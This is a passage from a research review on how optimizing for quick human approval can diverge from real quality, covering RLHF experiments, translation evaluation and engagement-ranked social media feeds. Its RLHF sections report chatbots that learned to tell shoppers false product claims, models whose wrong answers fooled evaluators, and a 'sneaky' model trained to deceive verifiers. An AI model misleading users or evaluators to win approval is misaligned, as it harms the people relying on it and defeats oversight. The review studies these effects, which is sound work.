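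Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the reward model's input by design, because people with little time can't check every answer against a long article, and the human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole text either. They added that widely used training software shortens long inputs, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on longer ones. Chandna and colleagues object that the judges in the earlier research had other information to help them, and that the original paper never mentioned the restrictions.

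The reply is partly convincing, since evaluators with three minutes couldn't read the whole story either. But the paper presented its training as standard practice, and most developers would treat it as a bug if they discovered that neither the chatbot nor the reward model could see the story. The reading experiment is better understood as a test of what happens when judges reward what looks good because they can't see the rest, the situation Lang and colleagues analyzed in theory. Its result is probably much too high as an estimate of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

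Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they found nothing that casts doubt on the evaluators' verdicts. Experienced evaluators with a financial incentive approved far more wrong answers after the model was trained than before, and this holds whatever led the model to write them. So the label gap can widen sharply on optimized outputs, at least when training gives a model no better way to earn approval.

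We don't yet know whether the corrected model would mislead people less. It got 28% of questions wrong instead of about half, so it has fewer chances to mislead anyone. But its remaining errors could be as convincing as the original model's, or more so, and accuracy doesn't measure how convincing errors are.

The programming result has fewer problems, because its reward came from running the programs and didn't depend on a story. The experiment's code still cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's output to 384 tokens, which may have favored short, dense programs that people find hard to read. Chandna and colleagues doubt that these limits explain most of the effect on programming, but they didn't retrain a programming model without them. The human evidence is also weaker than for the reading task, because it comes from ten evaluators and the rise in their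 error rates was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

### Ratings before and after the outcome is known

An evaluator limited to three minutes could in principle have checked the answer with more time, but a shopper who rates an assistant before the product arrives can't check the outcome because it hasn't happened yet. The rating then depends on what the shopper expects to happen, and the assistant's advice shapes that expectation.

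In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem first with simulated shoppers and then with real people. In their main task, a customer wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can choose one of three options or buy nothing. A chatbot can see a full table of features and prices, but the customer can't see the features and has to ask the chatbot about them.

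They scored each outcome by its real value to the customer, which they call utility:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product without the required feature scores −1.
- Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. If the cheapest suitable television costs $1,000 and the customer pays $1,250, the score is 0.8.

The training used a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, instead of people. The model played the customer, decided what to buy and chose the better of two conversations. In one version, it chose immediately after the conversation. In the other, it first received information about the outcome, such as whether the product had the required feature. Liang and colleagues call the second kind of feedback hindsight.

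With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily during training while utility fell. One chatbot, based on Llama-2-7B, ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and an average utility of −0.71, which is worse than a customer would have done by buying nothing. The chatbot had learned to tell customers what they wanted to hear, for example that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The same base model trained on hindsight feedback ended with lower satisfaction (0.41) but higher utility (0.18).

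Simulated restaurant recommendations and course advice produced the same pattern. Direct preference optimization lowered utility somewhat less, but still to −0.51, while satisfaction reached 0.95.

The hindsight method doesn't require an especially good simulator. Utility still reached 0.12 when the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model predicted the outcomes. Liang and colleagues explain that prediction errors do little harm as long as they don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, because raising false hopes then doesn't increase the chatbot's reward.

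*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that satisfaction with AI assistants rose after RLHF, with evaluators giving more than 80% of responses the top rating. On a shopping benchmark, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, technically true statements that mislead, vague wording and unverified claims. These counts don't measure whether anyone came to believe something false.

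In a separate study, Liang and colleagues tested the effect on 200 people recruited through Prolific, an online research platform. They assigned 20 participants to each of 10 shopping scenarios. In each scenario, half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained on hindsight. Both were versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement and could keep or return it. All participants then rated the service again.

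| Average result among human participants | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

This is an unusually direct measurement of the label gap, because the same people rated the same conversation twice and only their information had changed. The quick rating was 1.09 points higher than the informed one for the first chatbot and practically equal to it for the second.

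A developer who collected only the quick ratings would have seen no real difference between the chatbots and might have released the worse one, which scored slightly higher. The quick ratings also would not have shown which conversations had gone badly with the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, because they correlated significantly with utility only for the other chatbot.

The study still doesn't show how much of the gap came from training, because participants didn't try the original Llama-3-8B. Some of the 1.09-point gap may have existed before training. The chatbots also learned from customers simulated by a language model, so the experiment shows that training on a model's quick approval can produce a chatbot that misleads people, but it didn't test training on human approval.

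The p-values are also probably too small, because the significance tests treat all 200 participants as independent. The chatbots' answers were fixed in advance, so participants in the same scenario who asked the same chatbot the same question read the same reply. The differences are large, but they come from ten scenarios in a single kind of task, and participants were shopping to meet an assigned requirement instead of for something they wanted.

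### Changing the judges' task

Hindsight improves a rating by adding information. Giving judges more time is a simpler remedy. In the study by Evans and colleagues, more time raised accuracy on questions that no system had optimized. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) similarly found that participants with enough time judged the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of sources better than those in a hurry.

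Access to an AI assistant removed part of that benefit. Among participants with enough time, those who could use a language model throughout scored 34.0% on trustworthiness, compared with 44.3% for those without one. The difference was modest and, according to the paper, should be interpreted cautiously. But it could mean that people use extra time less well when an assistant has already given them an answer.

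More time may also help less with optimized outputs than with ordinary ones. Another ten minutes of testing will find more bugs if they are in places people usually test, but the programs that fooled Wen and colleagues' evaluators had already passed those tests. Invented statistics are different, because a reader with fifteen minutes could have checked them against the passage. Wen and colleagues used a single time limit for each task and did not compare more and less skilled evaluators, so we can't tell from their data how far the false positive rate would have fallen with more time.

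A different approach is to train the model to write answers that people can check quickly. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small models, called verifiers, to predict whether a solution was correct. They then trained a "helpful" model to write correct solutions that the verifiers would accept, and a "sneaky" model to write wrong solutions that the verifiers would also accept. People with limited time judged solutions from different stages of training. Their accuracy rose over the course of the helpful model's training and fell over the course of the sneaky model's.

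Optimization can therefore make people better or worse at judging, depending on what is rewarded. The researchers rewarded the sneaky model for deception, so it doesn't show what ordinary training does. The helpful model is more encouraging, and Kirchner and colleagues suggest the method could help people supervise much more capable systems. But the verifiers learned from solutions already known to be correct or incorrect, and developers usually turn to quick approval because they don't have that information.

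## Comparisons of crowd workers and experts as systems improve

Few researchers have trained a system on quick approval and then measured how well people judge its outputs. Researchers more often give the same finished outputs to cheap raters and experts, which directly measures the gap between their labels. Machine translation has an unusually long record of such comparisons. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has run a public evaluation since 2006, and professional translators have re-rated several generations of participating systems. These comparisons can show whether cheap raters fall behind as outputs improve, but they are weaker evidence about systems optimized for the raters' own approval.

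### Non-expert labels on simple tasks

The classic evidence for cheap labels comes from easy tasks. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to label data that experts had already labeled. They collected ten labels per item and paid $25.82 for 21,690 labels.

In one task, workers rated how strongly news headlines expressed six emotions and how positive or negative each headline was overall. A single worker's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.43 on average, while one expert's correlated with the other experts' at 0.58. Overall, the averaged ratings of four workers were enough to match one expert. Matching an expert took two workers for anger, disgust and sadness, five for positive or negative tone, seven for joy and nine for surprise. For fear, even ten workers fell slightly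 short, at 0.69 compared with 0.71.

The other tasks went about as well. Ten workers voting together were right 89.7% of the time about whether one sentence followed from another, while experts agreed with each other on 91% to 96% of such questions. Workers' choices for the meaning of "president" matched the expert label in 176 of 177 passages, and in the remaining passage the expert label was wrong.

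A headline or a pair of sentences contains nearly everything a rater needs to judge it, and averaging the workers' labels removed much of their error, evidently because it differed from person to person. Translation is harder to judge in both respects. A rater who sees only one sentence of a news article can't tell whether it fits the rest, and averaging the ratings of ten such raters doesn't help because they all lack the same context.

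### Claims of human parity

Early studies of translation also supported using cheap raters. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) cite two that found crowd workers adequate, one from 2009 and one that used systems from 2012. They point out that both studies tested much weaker systems than today's and usually compared crowd workers with developers of translation software, not translators.

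In 2018, Microsoft researchers reported that their Chinese–English system translated news as well as professionals did. Their evidence came from bilingual crowd workers who rated isolated sentences. Läubli and colleagues gave 299 of the sentences to two professional translators and to three language-technology researchers who were native speakers of Chinese. Each person ranked a professional translation, Microsoft's output and Google's output.

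Both the translators and the researchers ranked the professional translation first and Google's last. But only the translators preferred the professional translation to Microsoft's by a statistically significant margin, even though the researchers made more comparisons. The translators also agreed with each other more than the researchers did, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.25 compared with 0.13, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers could still see a large difference in quality but were much less sure of a small one.

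A second experiment used only professionals and varied whether they saw isolated sentences or whole documents. When they judged how well isolated sentences conveyed the Chinese source, they preferred the machine's version 49.5% of the time and the human's 41.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. With whole documents, they preferred the machine's version 37% of the time and the human's 52%, a statistically significant difference. Professionals who saw only isolated sentences could have missed inconsistencies like one in which Microsoft's system called the same event the "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the next.

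Professionals who saw only single sentences reached the same verdict as the crowd workers. Missing context was therefore enough to produce the original finding of parity, even with skilled raters.

In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, Toral (2020) tested three claims from WMT's 2019 campaign. Eight translators and six non-translators compared translations of about 300 sentences per language pair, with the neighboring sentences on screen and the full document available. The table shows how often each group preferred each version. The remaining judgments were ties.

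| Claim from 2019 | Translators | Non-translators |
|---|---|---|
| English–German: machine better than human | Human 37%, machine 35% | Human 37%, machine 42% |
| English–Russian: machine equal to human | Human 42%, machine 34% | Human 46%, machine 36% |
| German–English: machine equal to human | Human 46% and 57%, machine 34% and 35% (two translators) | Human 19%, machine 66% (one person) |

For English–German, neither group had a significant preference, which supported the claim of parity but not the claim of superiority. For English–Russian, the non-translators rejected parity as clearly as the translators did, so expertise can't explain why the 2019 raters had accepted it. The two groups disagreed sharply only on German–English, where the contrast came from a single non-translator.

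The German–English result also depended on which human translation the machine translation was compared with. The campaign's raters had compared every output with a reference translation instead of the German original. The machine translation was worded much more like that reference than the other human translation was, so similarity may have raised its score. Toral's translators found the machine translation about equal to the reference but significantly worse than the other human translation.

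### Professional error marking in 2020

A larger study, *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), had professionals assess outputs from WMT's 2020 campaign. It used ten translations, including human ones, of each of 1,418 English–German segments and 2,000 Chinese–English segments. Three professionals, from a pool of six per language pair, marked every error they found in each segment, up to five. This method, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), generally counts a major error as 5 points and a minor one as 1. Other professionals and a group of crowd workers rated the same translations from 0 to 6.

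Freitag and colleagues found that the campaign's ranking correlated poorly with the MQM ranking for English–German and negatively for Chinese–English. Their published ranks allow a comparison of all the groups by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that appear in the same order in two rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders.

| Who rated the translations | English–German: tau with MQM | Chinese–English: tau with MQM |
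|---|---|---|
| The campaign's own raters | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Crowd workers, 0–6 scale | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Professional translators, 0–6 scale | 0.96 | 0.98 |

By this measure, the campaign's Chinese–English ranking was unrelated to the professionals' ranking rather than opposed to it. More surprisingly, the English–German column shows that the 276 crowd workers came much closer to the professionals than the campaign's raters, who were 100 researchers and translators. One likely reason is that the campaign had only 0.47 usable ratings per segment and rated different documents for different systems, whereas the crowd workers rated every segment of every translation. Some of the poor correlation may therefore reflect too few ratings rather than poor judgment.

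The crowd workers still underestimated how much better the human translations were. On the same seven-point scale, professionals rated the best English–German human translation 1.21 points above the best machine translation, while crowd workers rated it 0.20 points above. For Chinese–English, the crowd workers' favorite was a machine translation that the professionals ranked seventh.

The crowd workers and the campaign's raters may have made the same error in judging one of the human translations, which linguists had produced by rewording an existing German translation as much as they could. The professionals ranked it third, above every machine translation, while the crowd workers ranked it fifth and the campaign's raters ranked it last. Freitag and colleagues suggest that less expert raters prefer literal translations because these are easier to check. The labelers in Ziegler and colleagues'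 summarization experiment may have rewarded copying for the same reason.

Professionals ranked the systems in almost the same order whether they marked errors or gave simple ratings. For individual segments, however, the two methods correlated at only about 0.5. Professional marking is also expensive. To reach a tau of 0.9 with the full results, evaluators would need about 951 ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English.

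### WMT's evaluation since then

WMT has since moved towards error marking. Its main method is now error span annotation, in which raters highlight each error, label it minor or major, and then score the whole segment from 0 to 100. For some language pairs, professionals use MQM.

Careful raters no longer usually rank human translations first. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) reviewed WMT's MQM results and found that a human translation ranked first for five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but for none of three in 2024. That year, human translations came second for Japanese–Chinese, eighth for English–Spanish, and sixth and ninth for English–German, which had two.

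The larger campaigns that used error span annotation had similar results. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2024) placed human translations in the top group for 7 of 11 language pairs. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) placed them there for 6 of 15 pairs, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for 14 of 16.

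So claims of parity with human translation that professionals had rejected a few years earlier now hold for many language pairs, even when raters look for errors. However, the human translations used for comparison varied in quality. Kim and colleagues found at least one marked error in 19% to 87% of the human-translated segments, depending on the language pair. The 2025 raters included professional translators, university students and, for six pairs, a paid "expert crowd" from the labeling company Toloka.

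For 2026, WMT (2026) planned a contrastive evaluation and human ratings for all submitted systems except obvious outliers, instead of using automatic scores to choose which ones people would see. In a related task on automatic scoring, WMT (2026) said that any reference translations would be machine translations edited by people or selected by software. These replace the human translations that had been the usual standard for the field's automatic scores. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 383 raters, 102,060 rated items and 561,481 marked errors in the resulting data.

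### Why raters disagree

Better systems differ less from one another, and this narrower range alone can lower agreement. The 2025 campaign allows a rough test because, for most language pairs, all the raters scored the same translations. The table shows the correlation between their scores alongside the average scores of the best and worst translations in the main evaluation.

| Language pair | Correlation between raters | Best score | Worst score |
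|---|---|---|---|
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 0.96 | 78.5 | 0.9 |
| English–Bhojpuri | 0.85 | 94.9 | 1.7 |
| English–Ukrainian | 0.64 | 90.3 | 79.8 |
| English–Italian | 0.51 | 79.4 | 53.4 |
| English–Japanese | 0.28 | 89.2 | 67.8 |
| English–Chinese | 0.23 | 88.4 | 70.5 |
| English–Maasai | 0.17 | 9.8 | 0.5 |

Raters mostly agreed more when the translations differed more. Across the twelve language pairs with an agreement figure, the rank correlation between agreement and the distance from best to worst score is 0.77. Twelve pairs with different raters can't establish the cause, and English–Ukrainian is a clear exception. But restriction of range would produce this pattern, and it would affect agreement between crowd workers and experts in the same way.

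Raters with high agreement were not necessarily careful either. The English–Ukrainian raters spent about 0.3 seconds per source word, but reading both the source and the translation at 240 words a minute would take about 0.5 seconds per source word. Kocmi and colleagues found that neither speed nor the number of marked errors predicted agreement.

Raters who hurry certainly leave errors unmarked. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had two new groups judge eight English–Russian translations from the 2024 campaign. One group, in-house raters with advanced English, used nearly the same method as WMT's raters. The other, 13 professional translators, used a new method with finer grades of severity and separate scores for accuracy and fluency.

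| Raters | Median time per segment | Errors marked per segment | Share of the translators' errors also marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's raters | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 21% |
| In-house raters | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 52% |
| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | – |

Popov and colleagues conclude that the choice of raters may matter more than the method. But time could explain much of the difference between the two groups of raters. Dividing errors by median time gives roughly 1.1 per minute for WMT's raters and 1.4 for the in-house raters, so the in-house raters may simply have looked for longer. They may also have taken longer because they saw more errors and needed time to mark them.

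WMT's raters nevertheless ranked the eight translations in much the same order as the professional translators did. The tau between the two groups' average scores is 0.79, the same as between the in-house raters and the translators. But the ranking from WMT's raters was less certain, since their scores put seven of the eight translations in a single statistical group, while the translators' scores separated seven groups. Most of the authors work at Yandex, whose system was among the eight, but it came fifth with both WMT's raters and the translators.

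Hurried raters can miss most errors and still rank systems correctly if they miss a similar share in every system, because the better system still gets the better average. The ranking is less reliable when some systems make mostly errors that are easy to see and others make mostly errors that are hard to see.

Some raters make careless mistakes that are harder to excuse. In the 2025 campaign, a machine-translation researcher re-rated nine English–Serbian translations of 40 documents. The official raters had left nonexistent words unmarked and marked correct passages as errors. They had also been inconsistent in penalizing text written in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, giving such segments anywhere from 10 to 90 points. The researcher's scores kept most of the leading translations near the top but lowered two that the official raters had liked. These scores reflect one person's judgment,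 though the nonexistent words are clearer errors than most.

Other disagreements depend on taste. Popov and colleagues' translators ranked the human version third for accuracy and first for fluency, so the best translation depends on which matters more to the reader. A legal office and a fan of detective novels could reasonably choose differently. The Serbian researcher also marked passages that were unusually natural and idiomatic. A mid-ranked system had the most, more than the human translator, but it also made many grammatical errors. A method that only subtracts points for errors gives no credit for the idiomatic passages.

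Even careful raters differ over what counts as an error. The professional translators in Popov and colleagues' study marked only 65% of the errors that the in-house raters found. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that human raters in the 2025 campaign scored 47% on a measure of how closely their marks overlap, against 9% to 13% for the best automatic raters. An expert's judgment is therefore a noisy standard, and a crowd worker who disagrees with one expert may agree with another.

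Toral asks whether a difference that only translators notice should matter, since most people who use machine translation aren't translators. Perhaps it shouldn't if the difference is one of style, but a reader who doesn't know the original language can't notice that a festival has the wrong name or that a sentence is missing, and would usually want to know. In those cases the reader's satisfaction is a quick label that would change with more information.

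The evidence from translation supports all four explanations to some degree. Missing context was enough to produce the 2018 parity result, and closer competition probably accounts for much of the low agreement in recent campaigns. To separate the effects properly, researchers would need to have the same crowd workers and professionals rate old and new systems together, with equal time and context.

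### Why exploitation of the raters rarely appears

None of these explanations requires a system to have learned what its raters overlook. WMT's raters see a system's translations only after its developers have finished training it, so their ratings can't have influenced that training. A widening gap between crowd workers and experts could simply mean that the remaining errors are harder to find. The study by Wen and colleagues was different because its training rewards were a proxy for the evaluators' approval.

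Past human ratings can still influence new systems indirectly, because developers fit automatic metrics to them and some then train translation systems to score well on those metrics. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system in the 2025 campaign, was trained partly with XCOMET, a model fitted to human error marks, and a language model instructed to find errors. It ranked first on WMT's combined automatic score for nearly every language pair, but human raters often placed it lower. For English–Icelandic, professional translators gave it 63.2 points, below three other systems and the human translation, which received 87.5.

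Kocmi and colleagues suggest that training on the metrics may explain the difference. If so, the difference is mainly a model gap, because people could see problems that the automatic scores missed. It doesn't show that the system had passed its turning point, since nobody rated a version without the metric training. Human raters put the system in the top group for several language pairs, so the training may have helped overall.

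A direct test would be to train a translation system on 34-second ratings and have professional translators mark its errors before and after training. WMT's English–Russian raters missed about four-fifths of the errors that professionals marked, so a system could earn high ratings despite making many errors of the kinds they miss. Whether training would make those errors more common depends on whether they are easier to produce than correct translations or accompany something the raters like, such as smooth and literal wording.

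## Clicks and engagement in deployed feeds

Developers of translation systems usually get human ratings only after training, but the ranking of a social media feed depends directly on quick labels from its users. When someone clicks, replies or keeps watching, the platform records the action and uses it to decide what to show next.

A platform has far more posts available than anyone could read. For each candidate, a model predicts how likely the user is to take various actions, such as liking the post or commenting on it. In the simplest kind of ranking, the platform multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

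score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + …

Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that Facebook's weights in 2018 included 1 point for a like and 30 for a substantial comment. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.5% chance of leaving a substantial comment on it. The photo scores 0.35 with these weights. A political post with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a substantial comment scores 0.94, so it ranks higher even though the user is only a fifth as likely to like it.

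Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) note in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that Twitter's ranking in April 2023 used predictions of ten user actions, including replying to a tweet and spending at least two minutes on it.

R is the predicted engagement, Q is the actual engagement, and C is whether the user would want the post on reflection. Every visit produces new clicks, so a platform can continually compare R with Q and retrain its model whenever they differ, but it has no such supply of considered judgments (C).

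Selection pressure in a feed can be very strong. YouTube's recommendation system sorts through billions of videos, and picking the best of a billion random drafts would apply about 20 nats of optimization, twice the most that Gao and colleagues reached with best-of-n. The comparison is rough because no real feed would show users random videos, but a search this wide will find videos that attract clicks for bad reasons, even if they are extremely rare.

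Publishers add a second source of pressure, because they notice which posts do well and make more of them. In Gans's three-output example, the bad output made up 2% of drafts however often it won, but in a feed, imitators would increase its share. If they raised it to 10%, using the same ranking to choose among four drafts would give an average acceptability of 0.72 instead of 0.84, which is no better than choosing at random from the new mix.

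### How YouTube and Facebook replaced their proxies

Both companies have changed what their feeds optimize several times, usually after users complained or publishers adapted.

| Platform and period | Proxy | Sign that it had failed | Replacement or repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, until 2012 | Clicks | Viewers abandoned videos soon after clicking | Watch time |
| YouTube, after 2012 | Watch time | Viewers regretted some of the time they spent | Satisfaction surveys, and a model that predicts the answers |
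| Facebook, until 2014 | Clicks on links | People said they preferred more informative headlines | Reading time, and likes and comments relative to clicks |
| Facebook, 2014–2016 | Clicks corrected by reading time | Publishers still relied on clickbait | A filter for typical clickbait phrases |
| Facebook, from 2018 | Comments, reactions and reshares | Users reported worse feeds; publishers and parties turned to outrage | Lower weights for some signals |

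Ranking by clicks rewards a video whose title attracts viewers, whether or not they get what the title promised. *On YouTube's Recommendation System* gives the example of a tennis fan looking for footage of a Wimbledon match. The fan clicks on one video after another and finds people in their bedrooms talking about the match, but a ranking based on clicks counts each click in favor of the video that received it.

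Stronger optimization seems to have made the problem worse. According to Business Insider, YouTube's engineers applied machine learning to recommendations to maximize clicks, and views surged. The team then noticed that users often hopped from one video to the next instead of finishing long ones. In this rare case, the proxy stayed the same while the optimizer improved, but the account includes no figures for how much worse the recommendations became.

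When YouTube added watch time to the ranking in 2012, views immediately fell by 20% and the total time people spent watching rose, as YouTube told creators that year in *Why We Focus on Watch Time*. Some creators had already shortened their videos so that viewers would watch a larger share of them, and others had lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube warned that neither tactic would necessarily work, because the ranking favored videos that led to longer viewing sessions overall.

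Watch time had a less visible flaw, which is that people can spend time on videos they don't value. In a later account for YouTube, an engineer describes staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most people don't answer, so a model predicts the ratings they would have given. To check the model, YouTube keeps some of the answers out of training and compares them with the predictions.

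This check measures the model gap but not the label gap. YouTube acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. It also uses ratings from trained evaluators for news and science, and from doctors for health.

Facebook also began by using clicks to rank its feed. El-Arini and Tang (2014) reported in *News Feed FYI* that, 80% of the time, people in a survey preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read an article. Headlines that hid this information still got a lot of clicks, so they rose in the feed. Facebook's first remedy used two other behavioral signals, demoting links if people came straight back after clicking or if many people clicked but few liked or commented.

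Two years later, Peysakhovich and Hendrix (2016) wrote in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* that the change had helped but publishers still relied on clickbait. Facebook employees sorted tens of thousands of headlines by whether they withheld essential information or exaggerated the story. The company then built a filter for phrases common in clickbait and rare elsewhere, and demoted sites that consistently used them. That same month, Facebook started using people's ratings of how informative they found stories (Poynter, 2016). Bilton (2017) described another update the following May, aimed at the same two faults in headlines.

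Facebook didn't say in its announcements how much clickbait remained after each rule. Publishers may have found new phrasings each time, or each rule may have caught only some of the original clickbait. Either would explain why the company needed several rules in under three years.

### Meaningful interactions

In 2018, Facebook changed its feed to favor posts that start conversations. Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, gave the examples of a friend seeking advice and a news article prompting discussion. Internally, the company called its new metric "meaningful social interactions".

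To set these weights, Facebook surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also ran experiments in which some posts got a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. But Metz quotes a researcher, Jenna Burrell, who noted that the documents mention no survey about the content of the posts or comments. A friendly comment and a furious one of the same length therefore received the same 30 points.

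The surveys also described interactions from before the change. Once comments counted for so much, publishers had a reason to provoke them. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, quote an internal report in which one Polish political party estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The head of BuzzFeed complained that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

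Facebook's own evidence supported the complaints from parties and publishers, who have reasons to blame the company for their own choices. BuzzFeed, for example, had lost 13% of its traffic. In a November 2018 analysis, a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites got more clicks when the posts containing them had more negative comments. In repeated Facebook surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen.

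Meanwhile, the company's main metrics looked good. Tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users.

Facebook later reduced the weight of some signals. The "angry" reaction initially counted for 5 points, the same as any other emoji. Facebook later cut this to 1.5 and planned to set it to zero from about October 2020. In spring 2020, for posts on civic and health topics, Facebook reduced the boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Early tests showed that this helped reduce false content. When staff proposed extending the change, Mark Zuckerberg said the company wouldn't launch it if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions, the metric whose side effects the staff were trying to repair.

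### Asking users about the posts they see

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues measured how often Twitter's feed ranked posts differently from how 806 American users would. Company statements and leaked memos can't show this. A browser extension recorded and hid the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

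Overall, participants rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones. For political tweets, they rated the algorithm's selection 0.18 standard deviations lower. If the ratings followed a normal distribution, a random tweet from the algorithm would be rated higher than a random chronological one about 52% of the time overall, but only 45% of the time when both were political.

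The political tweets that the algorithm selected were angrier than those in the chronological feed, by 0.75 standard deviations, and also made readers angrier. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the chronological feed. So the algorithm increased engagement, though users only slightly preferred its selection overall and liked its political tweets less.

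The chronological feed is an imperfect baseline because the algorithm's past suggestions influenced whom people followed, and the accounts they followed may have learned to write posts that the algorithm promotes. Both effects would make the two feeds more alike and the measured difference smaller. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

A later study asked people about their values instead of about individual posts. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024. Participants completed a questionnaire on 19 values, such as tolerance and hedonism. The researchers then compared the values expressed by posts in the "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts the user follows,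 with those expressed by posts in the "For You" feed, which the algorithm selects.

Posts from followed accounts reflected people's stated values, but the values the algorithm amplified were, on the whole, negatively correlated with those stated values. The researchers write in Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike* that the algorithm was most likely to amplify posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and most likely to demote posts about caring for others, being dependable and protecting nature.

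The researchers trace the mismatch to replies. Most engagement was likes and reposts, which usually went to posts that matched people's values. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but people often replied to object. The posts in "For You" resembled the posts people had replied to more closely than this small share would justify, which suggests that the algorithm gave replies much more weight than likes or reposts. If so, objecting to a post led the algorithm to show people more posts like it. This error would be shared across replies, so collecting more of them wouldn't correct it.

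The study was observational, so it can't show that replies caused the mismatch. The algorithm's selection was more than four times as misaligned for Democrats as for Republicans. The researchers think this is because Democrats object more to the posts they reply to. Epstein also told 404 Media that X might contain more right-wing content (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026).

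Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, provided some support for the explanation based on replies. He said that predicted replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts that provoke anger to get a response. He also said that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude when the company made predicted replies count 15 times as much for friends' posts. That change was closer to an experiment than the study was, but Bier published neither the data nor a definition of ragebait.

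Neither this study nor the one by Milli and colleagues tests whether feeds drift further from what people care about as algorithms get better at reading their behavior, although Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) presents this study as showing that they do. Each study compared one algorithm, at one level of optimization, with a chronological or unranked alternative. That comparison can't show whether the gap was still widening at that level, or whether a weaker version of the same ranking would have served users better than both feeds.

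### Impulse and reflection

Engagement can rise whether a user's experience gets better or worse. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain why in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* by modeling a user with two conflicting sides, one that consumes content on impulse and one that looks ahead and tries to do what is best in the long run. The platform can observe what the user does, but not which side decided.

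An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Someone opens a video app in which one video is worth watching, with a value of 5. Every further video has a value of −1 because the person would rather do something else. After each video, the person plays another on impulse with probability p. Otherwise, on reflection, they close the app once nothing worthwhile is left. The expected number of unwanted videos is p/(1 − p).

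| Change to the app | Worthwhile videos | p | Average videos watched | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Harder to stop | 1 | 0.8 | 5 | 1 |
| Much harder to stop | 1 | 0.9 | 10 | −4 |
| More worthwhile videos | 4 | 0.5 | 5 | 19 |

Making an app harder to stop using and adding more good videos both raise viewing from two videos to five. An engineer who counts videos would consider the two changes equally good, but the first reduces the value to the user from 4 to 1 and the second raises it from 4 to 19. More data wouldn't make engagement a better measure of value here, because engagement combines two kinds of choice that the data doesn't separate.

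In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, therefore, whether optimizing engagement harms users depends on which kind of content becomes more common. If adding good videos is the easiest way to increase viewing, users benefit. Once a platform has shown people most of its good videos, making the app harder to leave may be the easier way to gain another minute. Further optimization would then start to harm users, at a point that depends on the supply of content and could differ from one person's feed to another's.

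In the third row, the average value is negative, so a user who foresaw the whole session wouldn't open the app. This suggests that a platform could observe the user's reflective side by paying more attention to whether people come back than to how long they stay.

### Tests that change the pressure or the time horizon

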